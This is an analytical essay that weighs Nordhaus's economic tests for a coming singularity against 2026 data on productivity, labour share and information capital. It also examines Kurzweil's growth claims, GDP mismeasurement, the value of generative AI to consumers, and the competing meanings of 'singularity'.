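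### The seven tests

The table sets out the tests, mostly with figures from the 2017 revision by Nordhaus.

| Measure | What should happen as a singularity approaches | What happened in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shares | Consumers spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | Those goods lost a little of their share after 1929 | Negative |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
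| Capital share | Rises towards 100 percent | Near 40 percent, rising by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Prices of capital goods | Fall rapidly | Fell slowly, except for computers | Negative |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell by 0.2 percent a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100 percent | About 5 percent in 1960, 10 percent in 2012 | Positive |
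| Wage growth | Speeds up | 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s, 1.1 percent in 2000–13 | Negative |

For the spending test, Nordhaus compared prices and spending for about 90 kinds of consumer goods. Over all periods since 1929, a good whose relative price fell by 10 percent lost about 2 percent of its share of spending, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.8. Data from 1990 to 2013 alone imply an elasticity of about 1.2, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from one. Information technology showed no clear pattern. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by 21 percent a year and its share of spending grew, while video equipment became 11 percent cheaper each year and lost share. The spending result is the least important of the seven, because substitution between consumer goods could not produce unlimited growth in his model.

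The productivity test uses total factor productivity. Nordhaus considered faster productivity growth the theory's central prediction but a poor way to identify the cause, because many things besides computers could produce it. The lack of faster growth is therefore stronger evidence against the theory than faster growth would be in its favor.

The overall figures for capital combine types that differ greatly. Relative to output, the stock of software grew by 18 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, by 10 percent in the 1990s and by 3 percent from 2000 to 2012. The stock of computers and related equipment grew faster, but its growth also slowed, from 21 percent a year in the 1990s to 6 percent from 2000 to 2012, whereas the theory requires growth to speed up. Computers and related equipment fell from 0.7 percent of the value of all capital in 1990 to 0.5 percent in 2012, because their prices fell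 faster than the quantity firms bought rose. Most of the rise in information capital came from software, research and other intellectual property.

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus dropped the price and wage tests from the list, though he kept their data in an appendix. He added a test for productivity growth that official statistics might have missed, which was negative, and a direct estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. For the years since 1965, he estimated an elasticity of 1.19 assuming that technical progress had improved capital and labour evenly, but 0.83 assuming that it had steadily favoured one of them. In his model, the first value allows an economic singularity and the second rules it out. He called the result ambiguous because the data do not show which assumption is right. The revised list had six tests of production, two of them weakly positive.

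### Where the year 2100 comes from

Nordhaus projected a date from the two positive tests. In his simulation, growth passes his threshold of 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. The share was near 40 percent in 2015 and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would need

(80 − 40)/0.47 = 85 years,

which gives 2100. Fitting the trend to a different period moves the date by about 20 years either way. The paper's summary table gives the wait as 100 years.

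Information capital would take longer. Its share grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1960 and 2012, and would reach 80 percent around 2150 at that pace. At the slower pace since 1990, reaching 80 percent would take more than four centuries.

The straight line fits Nordhaus's own model poorly, because capital's share in the model climbs faster as growth speeds up. Suppose the production function has an elasticity of 1.25, capital improves by 10 percent a year, the economy invests 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital initially produces a third of a unit of output a year. When capital's share reaches 40 percent, it is rising by 0.63 percentage points a year. At that constant rate, the share would take 63 years to reach 80 percent, but in the model it takes only 46. A similar correction would bring the 2100 date forward by roughly two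 decades, which still leaves an economic singularity far away.

Nordhaus still concluded in the 2021 article that "the economic singularity is not near", as quoted in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. But his evidence predates the spread of AI systems that write text and software. The spreadsheets that Nordhaus (2021) deposited as *Data and Code for* the article carry dates from 2014 to 2019.

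### Productivity and pay in 2026

Productivity growth has recovered since Nordhaus wrote, but only to about its long-run average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. Manufacturing productivity has not recovered, growing by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019. These figures measure labour productivity, which also rises when firms give each worker more equipment, so this test is easier to pass than the one Nordhaus used.

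Growth in the most recent quarter looks much more dramatic. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years, but by 2.4 percent over the whole year to that quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had first estimated the yearly figure at 2.1 percent. Quarterly figures are volatile, and statisticians revise them heavily. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported a first estimate of 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025 too, and growth then dropped to 1.8 percent. The bureau must have since lowered the 2025 estimate, because the 2026 figure is the highest since 2020.

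The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and told Fortune (2026) that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" in which earlier investment in AI pays off. The official figure for 2025 was 2.1 percent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. If Brynjolfsson is right, AI is already noticeably improving living standards. But growth of 2.7 percent is normal for a good decade, and the rate would have to keep rising to support an economic singularity.

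Wages have not accelerated. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with a fall of 0.1 percent in the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). In the version of Nordhaus's model with an elasticity of 1.25, wages grow 80 percent as fast as output per worker. With productivity up by 2.4 percent, wages would have risen by about 1.9 percent under that model.

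### The capital share and information capital in 2026

Capital's share of income has moved the most. Workers received 52.7 percent of the output of nonfarm business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had reported a record low of 53.8 percent for the end of 2025, and its *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported another. Across the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing GDP. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

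Nordhaus counted all income other than workers' compensation as capital's share. By that definition, capital's share of nonfarm business output is now 47.3 percent. At his rate of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80 percent in 70 years, or about 2096. But the share has lately risen much faster, by 1.1 points in nine months, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent in about 2049. Nine months of data cannot support such a forecast, and later revisions may shrink the rise, but the date clearly depends strongly on which years set the trend.

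Information capital has grown too. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the Takeoff Tracker, which follows twelve measures inspired by Nordhaus's tests and updates them monthly. Software and research have continued to grow as a share of business capital. Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment was falling when Nordhaus wrote, but it has returned to its level of the early 2000s. This is a modest change given how much companies have spent on AI.

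The tracker rates two of its twelve measures as strong evidence of takeoff: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business capital. It rates three as mild evidence and the other seven, including output growth, real interest rates and both measures of productivity, as neutral. The lab concludes that there is "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

For each measure, the lab fits a trend to the data up to 2019, takes its 2010 value, and simulates how the measure would have varied if it had stayed around that level. The lab calls the evidence strong if the past year's average is higher than in 95 percent of the simulations, and mild if it is higher than in 80 percent. A measure that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence, and the lab describes both of its strong measures as continuing earlier trends. Five of the twelve measures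 are now above the 80 percent mark, while chance alone would put two or three there.

The two signs that Nordhaus found positive are still positive, and capital's share has recently been rising faster. Productivity has improved from poor to average, but wages still contradict the theory.

### A test that may point the wrong way

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left out one of Nordhaus's tests, the ratio of capital to output, because it could not tell whether a rise or a fall would indicate a singularity. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise. The lab agrees that it could rise at first, if certain kinds of machines multiply before automation spreads far enough to raise output much. But once machines do most of the work, each unit of capital should produce more and more, and the ratio would then fall.

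Nordhaus's own equations support the lab. In his production function with an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of effective capital to output rises from 1 and levels off at about 190. Effective capital adjusts for quality, so a machine that is twice as good counts as two. If statisticians counted machines without this adjustment, the ratio would eventually fall each year at the rate machines improve. Official figures adjust for quality imperfectly, so the measured ratio could rise or fall. Its slow decline up to 2012 is therefore weak evidence against a singularity. The negative results for productivity, wages and the prices of capital goods are more convincing.

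### A threshold that nobody has crossed

Many readers interested in AI rejected the idea of testing economic data for a coming singularity. In an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter objected that intelligence which improves itself after crossing a threshold is "almost by definition invisible in present data". On this view, the economy would look normal until machines could do the research, and the tests would turn positive only afterwards.

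The objection holds for some models. In Moravec's equations, computing power stays close to its old trend until a few years before it becomes infinite, and Davidson and colleagues' simulation goes from automated software research to a singularity within six years. National figures for wages or capital would barely show such a change in advance, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy.

Nordhaus's model has no such threshold, and capital's share has to rise a long way before growth takes off, so the tests give decades of warning if the model is right. But the tests cannot show that the model is right, because capital's share could be rising just as slowly in 2026 even if a research explosion were about to begin.

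Hanson made a similar point more sympathetically. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he accepted that Nordhaus's model doesn't fit the data, but added that it is "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity". He asked for another simple model that fits the data better. This is a fair challenge to people who dismiss the tests, since a theory that fits any data from before the event gives no reason to expect it soon.

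One participant in a forum thread, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, considered more carefully how much the tests should count. They thought that slow productivity growth and the century-long projections were both real evidence against an early singularity, and that, on economic arguments alone, the chance of one by 2100 was probably below half. They reasoned that acceleration tends to persist, so about forty years of relative stagnation make further stagnation likely and might delay a singularity by 20 to 40 years compared with Roodman's long-run projection. But they also noted that Nordhaus had used a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions, and that even a singularity a hundred years away would be among the most important facts about the future.

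Economists can expect a very large change without seeing it in the data yet. In July 2026 Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab behind the tracker, helped organise a statement whose signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates. The statement warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The tracker's data do not contradict this warning, because it concerns what much more powerful AI might do.

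Nordhaus stated his conclusion only "as of today" and hoped the tests would provide a "running scoreboard" of whether growth was stagnating, steady or accelerating. The tests would be less useful in a fast transition. If the transition took fifty years, economists could debate the signs at length as they built up, but if it took six, they might get only a few annual readings, the last of them subject to revision, before growth had changed.

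### Growth can accelerate while capital's share stays constant

One of the main tests, whether capital's share of income is changing, could also miss a gradual acceleration. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which growth speeds up for 150 years while capital's share stays constant.

Capital's share of income can stay constant as machines take over more tasks, if two opposing forces are equally strong. Automation raises the share because a larger part of the economy then pays its income to the owners of capital. Capital accumulation makes machine-produced goods cheaper, which lowers the share when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

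Growth accelerates all the same. Let m be the fraction of tasks that machines do. With a constant workforce and a constant capital share,

growth of output = growth of technology + m × growth of capital.

In the simulation, technology improves by 2 percent a year. If capital grows about as fast as output, growth is roughly 2/(1 − m) percent a year, where m is the share of tasks that machines do. That is 4 percent when machines do half the tasks, 10 percent when they do four fifths and 20 percent when they do nine tenths. An economy could thus reach Nordhaus's threshold with the same capital share it had at the start.

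Capital's share stays constant only if automation proceeds at exactly the right speed. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and capital per worker grows by 4 percent a year. Machines must then take over another 0.5 percent of all tasks each year. Capital's share rises if they take over more and falls if they take over less. Aghion and colleagues call this "very much a knife-edge condition", so a perfectly constant share for 150 years is unlikely. But the test could still mislead if the forces roughly balanced for twenty or thirty years, because capital's share might then drift by a few points, as it often has, while growth doubled.

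The productivity and wage tests would detect this acceleration. When labour's share is constant, wages per worker grow as fast as output per worker. Nordhaus was therefore wise to use several tests, although he based his projected date on the two measures of capital's share.

### Capital's share can rise without a singularity

The opposite error is also possible, because a high capital share may be left over from earlier automation. In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the economy alternates between thirty years of steady automation and thirty years with none. At one point in the cycle, capital's share is high while growth is slow, which they think looks at least superficially like the recent American economy.

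The rise in capital's share of income may also have little to do with automation. Nordhaus warns that his measure of capital income includes depreciation, mineral royalties and some of what self-employed people earn from their work. For the economy as a whole, it also includes a large amount for the use of owner-occupied homes. He notes that some researchers attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors. Firms that gain the power to charge higher prices can also increase their profits at the expense of wages without any new technology.

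The recent fall in the labour share is too large for Nordhaus's model to explain. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth of 2.4 percent in output per worker should reduce the share by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. It fell by more than a percentage point in nine months. Machines may have begun to take over workers' tasks, a process the model does not represent separately, or profits may have risen for other reasons. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) reports that output per hour grew while pay lagged behind, which is consistent with either explanation.

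One of the tracker's measures could help distinguish between them. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to the owners of capital, added up across every stage of the supply chain. If machines were starting to build machines without human help, this share should approach 100 percent early on. It has been flat or slightly falling, which suggests that the rise in capital's share across the economy does not yet come from machines reproducing themselves.

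Errors in measuring quality cannot explain away the rise either. Productivity figures depend on how well statisticians measure improvements in goods, but capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital mainly compare amounts of money. If official statistics miss how much better a phone has become, the figures for the phone maker's wages and profits are still correct. The most common complaint about digital statistics therefore largely does not apply to these two tests, which are the two that support Nordhaus's theory.

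### Whose singularity the tests could detect

The tests have almost no bearing on Vinge's claim, because a superhuman mind might not change wages or growth, and growth can speed up without one. They are relevant only to his expectation that automation would first spread through ever more skilled jobs. A steady labour share of income would not refute that expectation, because the few tasks left to people could become valuable enough to keep labour's share up.

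The tests also don't challenge Kurzweil's claim that computing gets exponentially cheaper, since Nordhaus took it as his starting point. They examine whether this progress speeds up the economy. If productivity growth had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil says the rate of technological progress does, it would now be about eight times as fast as in the mid-1990s. It is far slower than that. The Foundation for American Innovation calculated that his theory also implied American growth of at least 3.5 percent a year from about 2002, but growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021.

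The tests apply most directly to Nordhaus's economic singularity, and only to the gradual kind in which capital replaces labour over decades. Strong evidence for it would be several years in which capital's share of income rose by at least a percentage point a year while productivity and wage growth both accelerated. By late 2026, capital's share had been rising that fast for less than a year, and wages were barely growing.

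## Would national accounts record it?

Kurzweil has rarely put a number on economic growth, but he did in the original 2001 version of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Policymakers then thought the American economy could grow by about 3.5 percent a year without causing inflation. Kurzweil wrote that it could safely grow faster, and that long-term growth would continue at a double exponential rate. He expected recessions to become short and shallow, because better-informed firms would overstock less. In *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, a January 2026 review, the Foundation for American Innovation points out that he left the 3.5 percent passage out of later reprints.

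Growth did pass 3.5 percent in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the Great Depression came between those years. A shortfall lasting two decades is hard to excuse by saying, as Kurzweil could, that he was describing what the economy was capable of rather than what it would achieve, though that might excuse a few bad years.

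### Kling's numbers

The economist Arnold Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, worked out what the theory implied for living standards. If the rate of innovation doubles every decade, he reasoned, productivity growth should double too. He started from 3.5 percent a year in the decade ending in 2005, which gave 7 percent in the next decade and 14 percent in the one after. By 2025 productivity would have multiplied by

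1.07^10 × 1.14^10 = 7.3,

and an average income of $35,000 would have become more than $250,000 in the same purchasing power.

This looked less strange in 2005 than it does now. American productivity growth had risen from 1.6 percent a year between 1960 and 1992 to 3.8 percent between 2001 and 2004. It then fell back, and at the official rates, output per hour rose by only about 37 percent between 2007 and 2025.

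Kling asked whether the economy could outgrow the cost of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. He judged that it would have done so if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, and that the public debt would then look like "a molehill by 2040". He hoped for this outcome but was uneasy about a government that kept taking on obligations as if it were certain. He also saw a possible explanation for why shares have paid so much more than bonds, an old puzzle in finance. Investors who extrapolate in straight lines would keep underestimating growth and so paying too little for shares.

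### What Kurzweil thinks GDP leaves out

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He thinks much of the explanation is that GDP leaves out the growing value of digital products, many of which are free. One of his examples is a computer he used as a student. MIT paid $3.1 million for it in 1963, or about $30 million in 2023 dollars, and the whole price counted as economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful, yet counts for only the few hundred dollars its buyer pays.

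This comparison overlooks the adjustments statisticians make when they calculate growth. If a phone gets 10 percent better and its price stays the same, they should record 10 percent more output of phones. They then weight that increase by spending, so it adds little to GDP if phones are a small part of the economy. The weighting is sensible because it reflects what improvements are worth to buyers. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that each tenfold gain in computing power is worth less to people than the one before. But Kurzweil has a point that statisticians do not always adjust well for quality. According to Nordhaus, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still made no explicit correction for the improving quality of mobile phones in 2016.

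Kurzweil's other example is social media. He borrows a method from the writer Tim Worstall, who valued the time people spend on Facebook at the minimum wage. In 2020 about 72 percent of America's 258 million adults used social media, and Kurzweil's figure for time on Facebook is 35 minutes a day. At $7.25 an hour, that comes to

258 million × 0.72 × (35/60) × 365 × $7.25 = $287 billion a year.

The same method gives just over $1 trillion for all social media, at two hours and three minutes of use a day. Advertising on social media added only about $36 billion to GDP.

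The method probably overstates the gain. Someone who used to watch television for an hour and now scrolls through videos has gained only the difference in value between the two, but the calculation counts the whole hour as a gain. Direct experiments give a lower value. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025), a set of slides on a proposed measure of economic benefits, reports experiments in which researchers offered people money to give up Facebook for a month and made some of them follow through. The median American user wanted about $38. Kurzweil's method implies $129 a month for a typical user, more than three times as much, though the average in the experiments may have been higher than the median.

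Even $1 trillion was only about 5 percent of American GDP in 2020. If it had built up from nothing over fifteen years, counting it would have raised growth by about a third of a percentage point a year.

### When GDP falls and people gain

Still, the omission is real, and for some products GDP falls even though consumers gain. Brynjolfsson compares three cases. When people buy more cars or haircuts, both GDP and consumer surplus rise. When they make more use of a free map on their phones, consumer surplus rises and GDP stays the same. When Wikipedia replaces a printed encyclopedia, readers are better off, but GDP falls because nobody pays for the encyclopedia.

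Photography is a similar case to the encyclopedia. People took about 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from about 50 cents to nothing. Sales of digital cameras dropped from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023 as phones replaced them. Nordhaus roughly estimated that the extra photos were worth $25 billion to Americans in 2015.

Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the gains from new technology in the second half of the twentieth century. Collis, who works with Brynjolfsson on these surveys, uses this figure in his slides to argue that economists should measure welfare directly. But GDP did not necessarily miss the other 97 percent, because much of it reached buyers as lower prices, which statisticians count as a rise in real output. They cannot use this method to record improvements in products that were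 already free.

### Nordhaus's estimate, corrected

Nordhaus tried to put a ceiling on the error. Information technology made up about 11 percent of American GDP in 2002, and consumers bought 23 percent of it, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. He supposed that official figures underestimated productivity growth in these consumer products by 10 percent a year, which he called "surely an upper bound". He concluded that productivity growth for the whole economy would be too low by 0.025 percent a year. But the multiplication gives

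0.025 × 10 percent = 0.25 percent a year,

ten times as much. Nordhaus made this slip in 2015 and repeated it in the 2017 revision, where a nearly identical calculation is correct. In that one, he takes an estimate that statistics on telephone services were off by 2 percentage points a year because they included mobile phones too late. Communications made up 2.3 percent of consumer spending, so total consumption would have grown about 0.05 percent a year faster.

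His 2015 paper contained a second error. It included an estimate of $135 billion a year based on the time Americans spend online, but the assumptions behind that estimate give about $400 billion. He dropped the estimate in 2017. The larger figure was about 2 percent of GDP at the time, so spreading it over twenty years of internet use would add roughly 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

The corrections affect Nordhaus's conclusion that the mismeasurement "hardly makes a dent" in the slowdown in productivity growth. Output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, compared with a long-run average of 2.2 percent. An extra 0.25 points would close more than a third of that gap, if earlier statistics had no similar error. But it makes almost no difference to whether an economic singularity is near, since his threshold is growth of 20 percent a year.

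The other 77 percent of information technology went to businesses, and Nordhaus argued that any gains missed in measuring it would show up in the productivity of the firms that used it. If cheap internet services help an airline fill its planes, the airline's productivity rises, and so does the national figure. The argument works well for services that firms use up, but less well for computers they buy as equipment. GDP counts those computers as final products, so missing their improvement would still understate output.

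He also looked for hidden gains in the industries that use computers. If statisticians had underestimated how much computers improved, these industries would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. Between 1987 and 2014, total factor productivity grew by about 8 percent a year in computers and electronics, followed by 2.7 percent in air transport. Productivity growth did not accelerate across industries generally. The industries where it accelerated most included some that depend on computers, such as data processing, but also fishing, which does not depend on them.

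Syverson (2016) compared countries instead of industries in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. If unmeasured digital gains explained the slowdown, it should be worst in the countries that use or make the most information technology. But Syverson found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how much information technology they used or made. This is good evidence that the slowdown was mostly real, though it does not rule out a steady measurement error of similar size in every country.

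Some economists suspect a much larger error. *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S.* argues that American productivity growth may have accelerated this century while prices were actually falling, but describes the evidence as very incomplete. If the official figures missed two percentage points of growth a year, eight times Nordhaus's corrected ceiling, productivity would be growing by about 4 percent a year. That would be a historic boom, but less than a third of the rate Kling derived from Kurzweil.

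### What AI is worth to its users

Generative AI is the newest product that many people use without paying. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The shares who refused each amount form a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access.

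That average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by twelve months and 115 million users, the March figure gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. Consumers worldwide paid about $14 billion for these tools in 2025. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen reports that the total was $183 billion in July 2026, based on the latest survey. All of the increase since March came from new users, and the value to each user fell slightly.

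Valuations varied widely around the average. The median user in March wanted only about $11 to give up access, while 12 percent turned down even $500. The researchers capped each person's valuation at $500, so the total may be too low. The offers were also hypothetical, which can distort answers, though in the case of Facebook, people asked for more when they really stood to lose access.

The surplus grew by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. Counting it in full would have added about 0.2 percentage points to a year's growth in a GDP of roughly $30 trillion. In a broader estimate, Brynjolfsson values 24 kinds of digital product, from search to streaming, at $900 a month per person, or about 18 percent of average income. These results are preliminary. Adding up the categories may also understate their value, because losing both email and messaging would hurt more than losing either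 one while keeping the other.

| Possible omission from official figures | Effect on yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2003–17, by Brynjolfsson's estimate | 0.05 |
| Generative AI, July 2025 to July 2026 | about 0.2 |
| Consumer information technology, Nordhaus's ceiling, corrected | 0.25 |
| All 24 digital categories, if they grew from nothing in 30 years | about 0.6 |
| Amount needed to reach Kling's 14 percent, 2015–25 | about 12 |

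Consumer technology is only 2.5 percent of GDP, so statisticians would have to underestimate its improvement by about 480 percent every year for it alone to account for the missing 12 points. Free digital goods can explain part of a disappointing decade, but they are far too small to hide the growth Kurzweil's theory implies.

### Forecasts of double-digit growth

Some technologists still expect AI to show up in GDP soon. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes Elon Musk's forecast that double-digit growth would arrive within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. An OpenAI employee known as Roon guessed that American growth would exceed 5 percent in 2027.

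The foundation compared both forecasts with a simple statistical model, which used growth since the end of 2020 to predict each quarter from the previous two. It then calculated the range that should contain 99 percent of quarterly outcomes through 2027. A single quarter of 10 percent growth would fall well outside that range, but one slightly above 5 percent would fall inside it, so Roon could be right even if growth continued to follow its recent pattern.

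The model uses only about twenty quarters of data and leaves out the pandemic recession and the first rebound from it. Including them would have made the range far wider. A quarter of 10 percent growth would therefore be strong evidence of something new only if the economy was not recovering from a disaster. Musk's deadline is around mid-2027 at the latest.

Economists' forecasts of what AI will add to productivity growth are much lower. Collis lists 0.07 percentage points a year from Daron Acemoglu, 0.5 from Tyler Cowen and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested that AI might add nothing to the trend because it becomes the main source of it, as earlier technologies did. On that view, steady growth of 2 percent would not mean AI had failed, since growth might have been slower without it.

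Some of the gains may already be visible. In March 2026, Imas judged in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised American data showed signs of them, and noted that the economist Jason Furman had come to agree with Brynjolfsson about this. If so, AI is reaching GDP in the ordinary way, through firms that produce more, and Kurzweil has less need to explain why GDP does not show it.

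### Value that nobody can tax

Kling's hope that growth would pay off the public debt depends on whether governments can tax the gains. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the hope fails if Kurzweil's 2024 explanation is right. Governments tax wages, profits and sales, and a free product generates little of any of them. The average user in the 2026 survey values AI tools at about $1,500 a year, but does not have an extra $1,500 that could be taxed to fund health care. A country could become far richer in this sense and still be unable to pay its pensions.

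The foundation sees one way around this. Sellers who know enough about each customer could charge each one close to the most that person would pay, turning consumer surplus into taxable revenue. But users would lose what the sellers gained. If the product had not changed, statisticians should treat the new charge as a price increase, so inflation-adjusted GDP would not rise.

Better digital products could even shrink the economy. The foundation cites Aguiar and colleagues (2021), whose research suggests that better video games led young men to work less. If AI mainly makes leisure more enjoyable, people might choose to earn less and be happier, while output and tax revenue fall. The foundation's author expects the typical American's measured living standards to improve only modestly by 2035.

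### Can Kurzweil's claim still be tested?

If slow GDP growth is compatible with a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, GDP cannot refute his claim. His 2001 remarks about growth were testable, and they did badly. Under the 2024 explanation, that failure doesn't count against his larger theory, but anyone who says the gains are outside GDP must show them in some other measure.

His own measure cannot record a singularity, because it values time at a fixed wage and people have only so many hours. If every American adult spent sixteen waking hours a day on social media, the method would give about $11 trillion a year, roughly half of GDP in 2020. After that the figure could grow only with the population or the minimum wage, however good the products became.

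Surveys of consumer surplus are better, but the AI survey has a ceiling too. With valuations capped at $500 a month and about 206 million adults of working age, it could never show more than about $1.2 trillion a year. Researchers could raise the offers as people came to value the tools more. If Kurzweil is right, repeated surveys should then show a surplus that grows ever faster and becomes large compared with the rest of the economy. The value to each user instead fell slightly between March and July 2026, though four months is too short a period to mean much.

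Hanson's and Nordhaus's senses of the word don't have this problem, since both are about output. In a 2008 Econlib discussion, a reader asked how an economy of services could double every month, and Kling answered that it would have to produce twice as much "real stuff" each month. A writer for the Foresight Institute proposed measuring any singularity by the growth rate of the world economy, arguing that smarter people or machines matter because they get more done.

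That would be too narrow for Vinge, but it fits much of what Kurzweil predicts. He expects technology to transform medicine and manufacturing as well as entertainment. Machines that built houses or cured diseases at a thousand times today's pace would produce things people buy, or at least change how many people have homes and how long they live, and official statistics already record all of these. The free products that GDP misses are mostly information, so Kurzweil's singularity would be more likely to show up in the statistics if it transformed more of the physical world.

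## Is one word used for too many things?

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). The first and last statements are consistent, because someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. The July statement is inconsistent with the December one and with any fixed meaning of the word.

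The meanings of "singularity" are easy to confuse because they come up in the same arguments, about the same machines and the same decades. Someone can give evidence for one meaning and draw a conclusion about another, or defend a failed forecast in one sense by pointing to a success in another. They can then treat cheaper computing, a new theorem and general bewilderment about the future all as signs of the singularity, without ever counting slow economic growth as evidence against it.

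### Three meanings, then nine

Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first separating the main meanings, in 1998. Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, quotes Bostrom's observation that even a single author sometimes meant different things on different occasions. Bostrom named three:

- verticality, when technology develops extremely fast
- superintelligence, when somebody creates superhuman artificial intelligence
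- unpredictability, when people can foresee nothing except perhaps what follows directly from physics

By 2010 Sandberg could list nine meanings. The last column of the table is not part of his list.

| Meaning | What happens | Does it need a superhuman mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | No |
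| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Somebody creates a mind smarter than any human | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | No |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, and ends in a crisis | No |
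| Inflection point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | No |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time | No |

Some of these meanings are nearly opposite. People who expect accelerating change think progress will keep speeding up, while the inflection point is when it starts to slow. Sandberg describes an attempt to fit S-curves to the history of physics that put the midpoint in 1925, so by the inflection-point definition, the singularity in physics would have come before the first electronic computer.

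The word "singularity" can also describe a threat, the complexity disaster. In Sandberg's example, a model of cities, larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person. Growth accelerates towards infinity until resources run short, and the city then collapses unless it finds a major innovation. Each innovation delays collapse for less time than the one before.

Sandberg adds that a singularity may be local or global, and may unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Combined with the nine meanings, these two scales and four speeds give 72 possibilities, though not all of them make sense. A forecaster who gives only a date for "the singularity" hasn't said which of them to expect.

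### Three schools and their strong claims

Yudkowsky (2007) grouped singularity thinkers into three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim". He put Kurzweil in the first, Vinge in the second, and Good and himself in the third.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely |
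| Event horizon | Minds that surpass human ones will make the future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create minds that are smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it nears physical limits |

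The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology could produce superhuman minds, which could improve themselves and make the future very strange. Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099.

If such machines arrive in 2045 and computing per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, Kurzweil's current rate, a dollar would buy about 1.5 trillion times as much computing in 2099 as in 2045. The event-horizon school denies that anyone can make such a forecast. The explosion school expects the gain much sooner. If machines did the research and each doubling took half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, the forty doublings needed for that gain would take less than three years. That prediction also contradicts the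 strong event-horizon claim, because it describes what superhuman minds will do.

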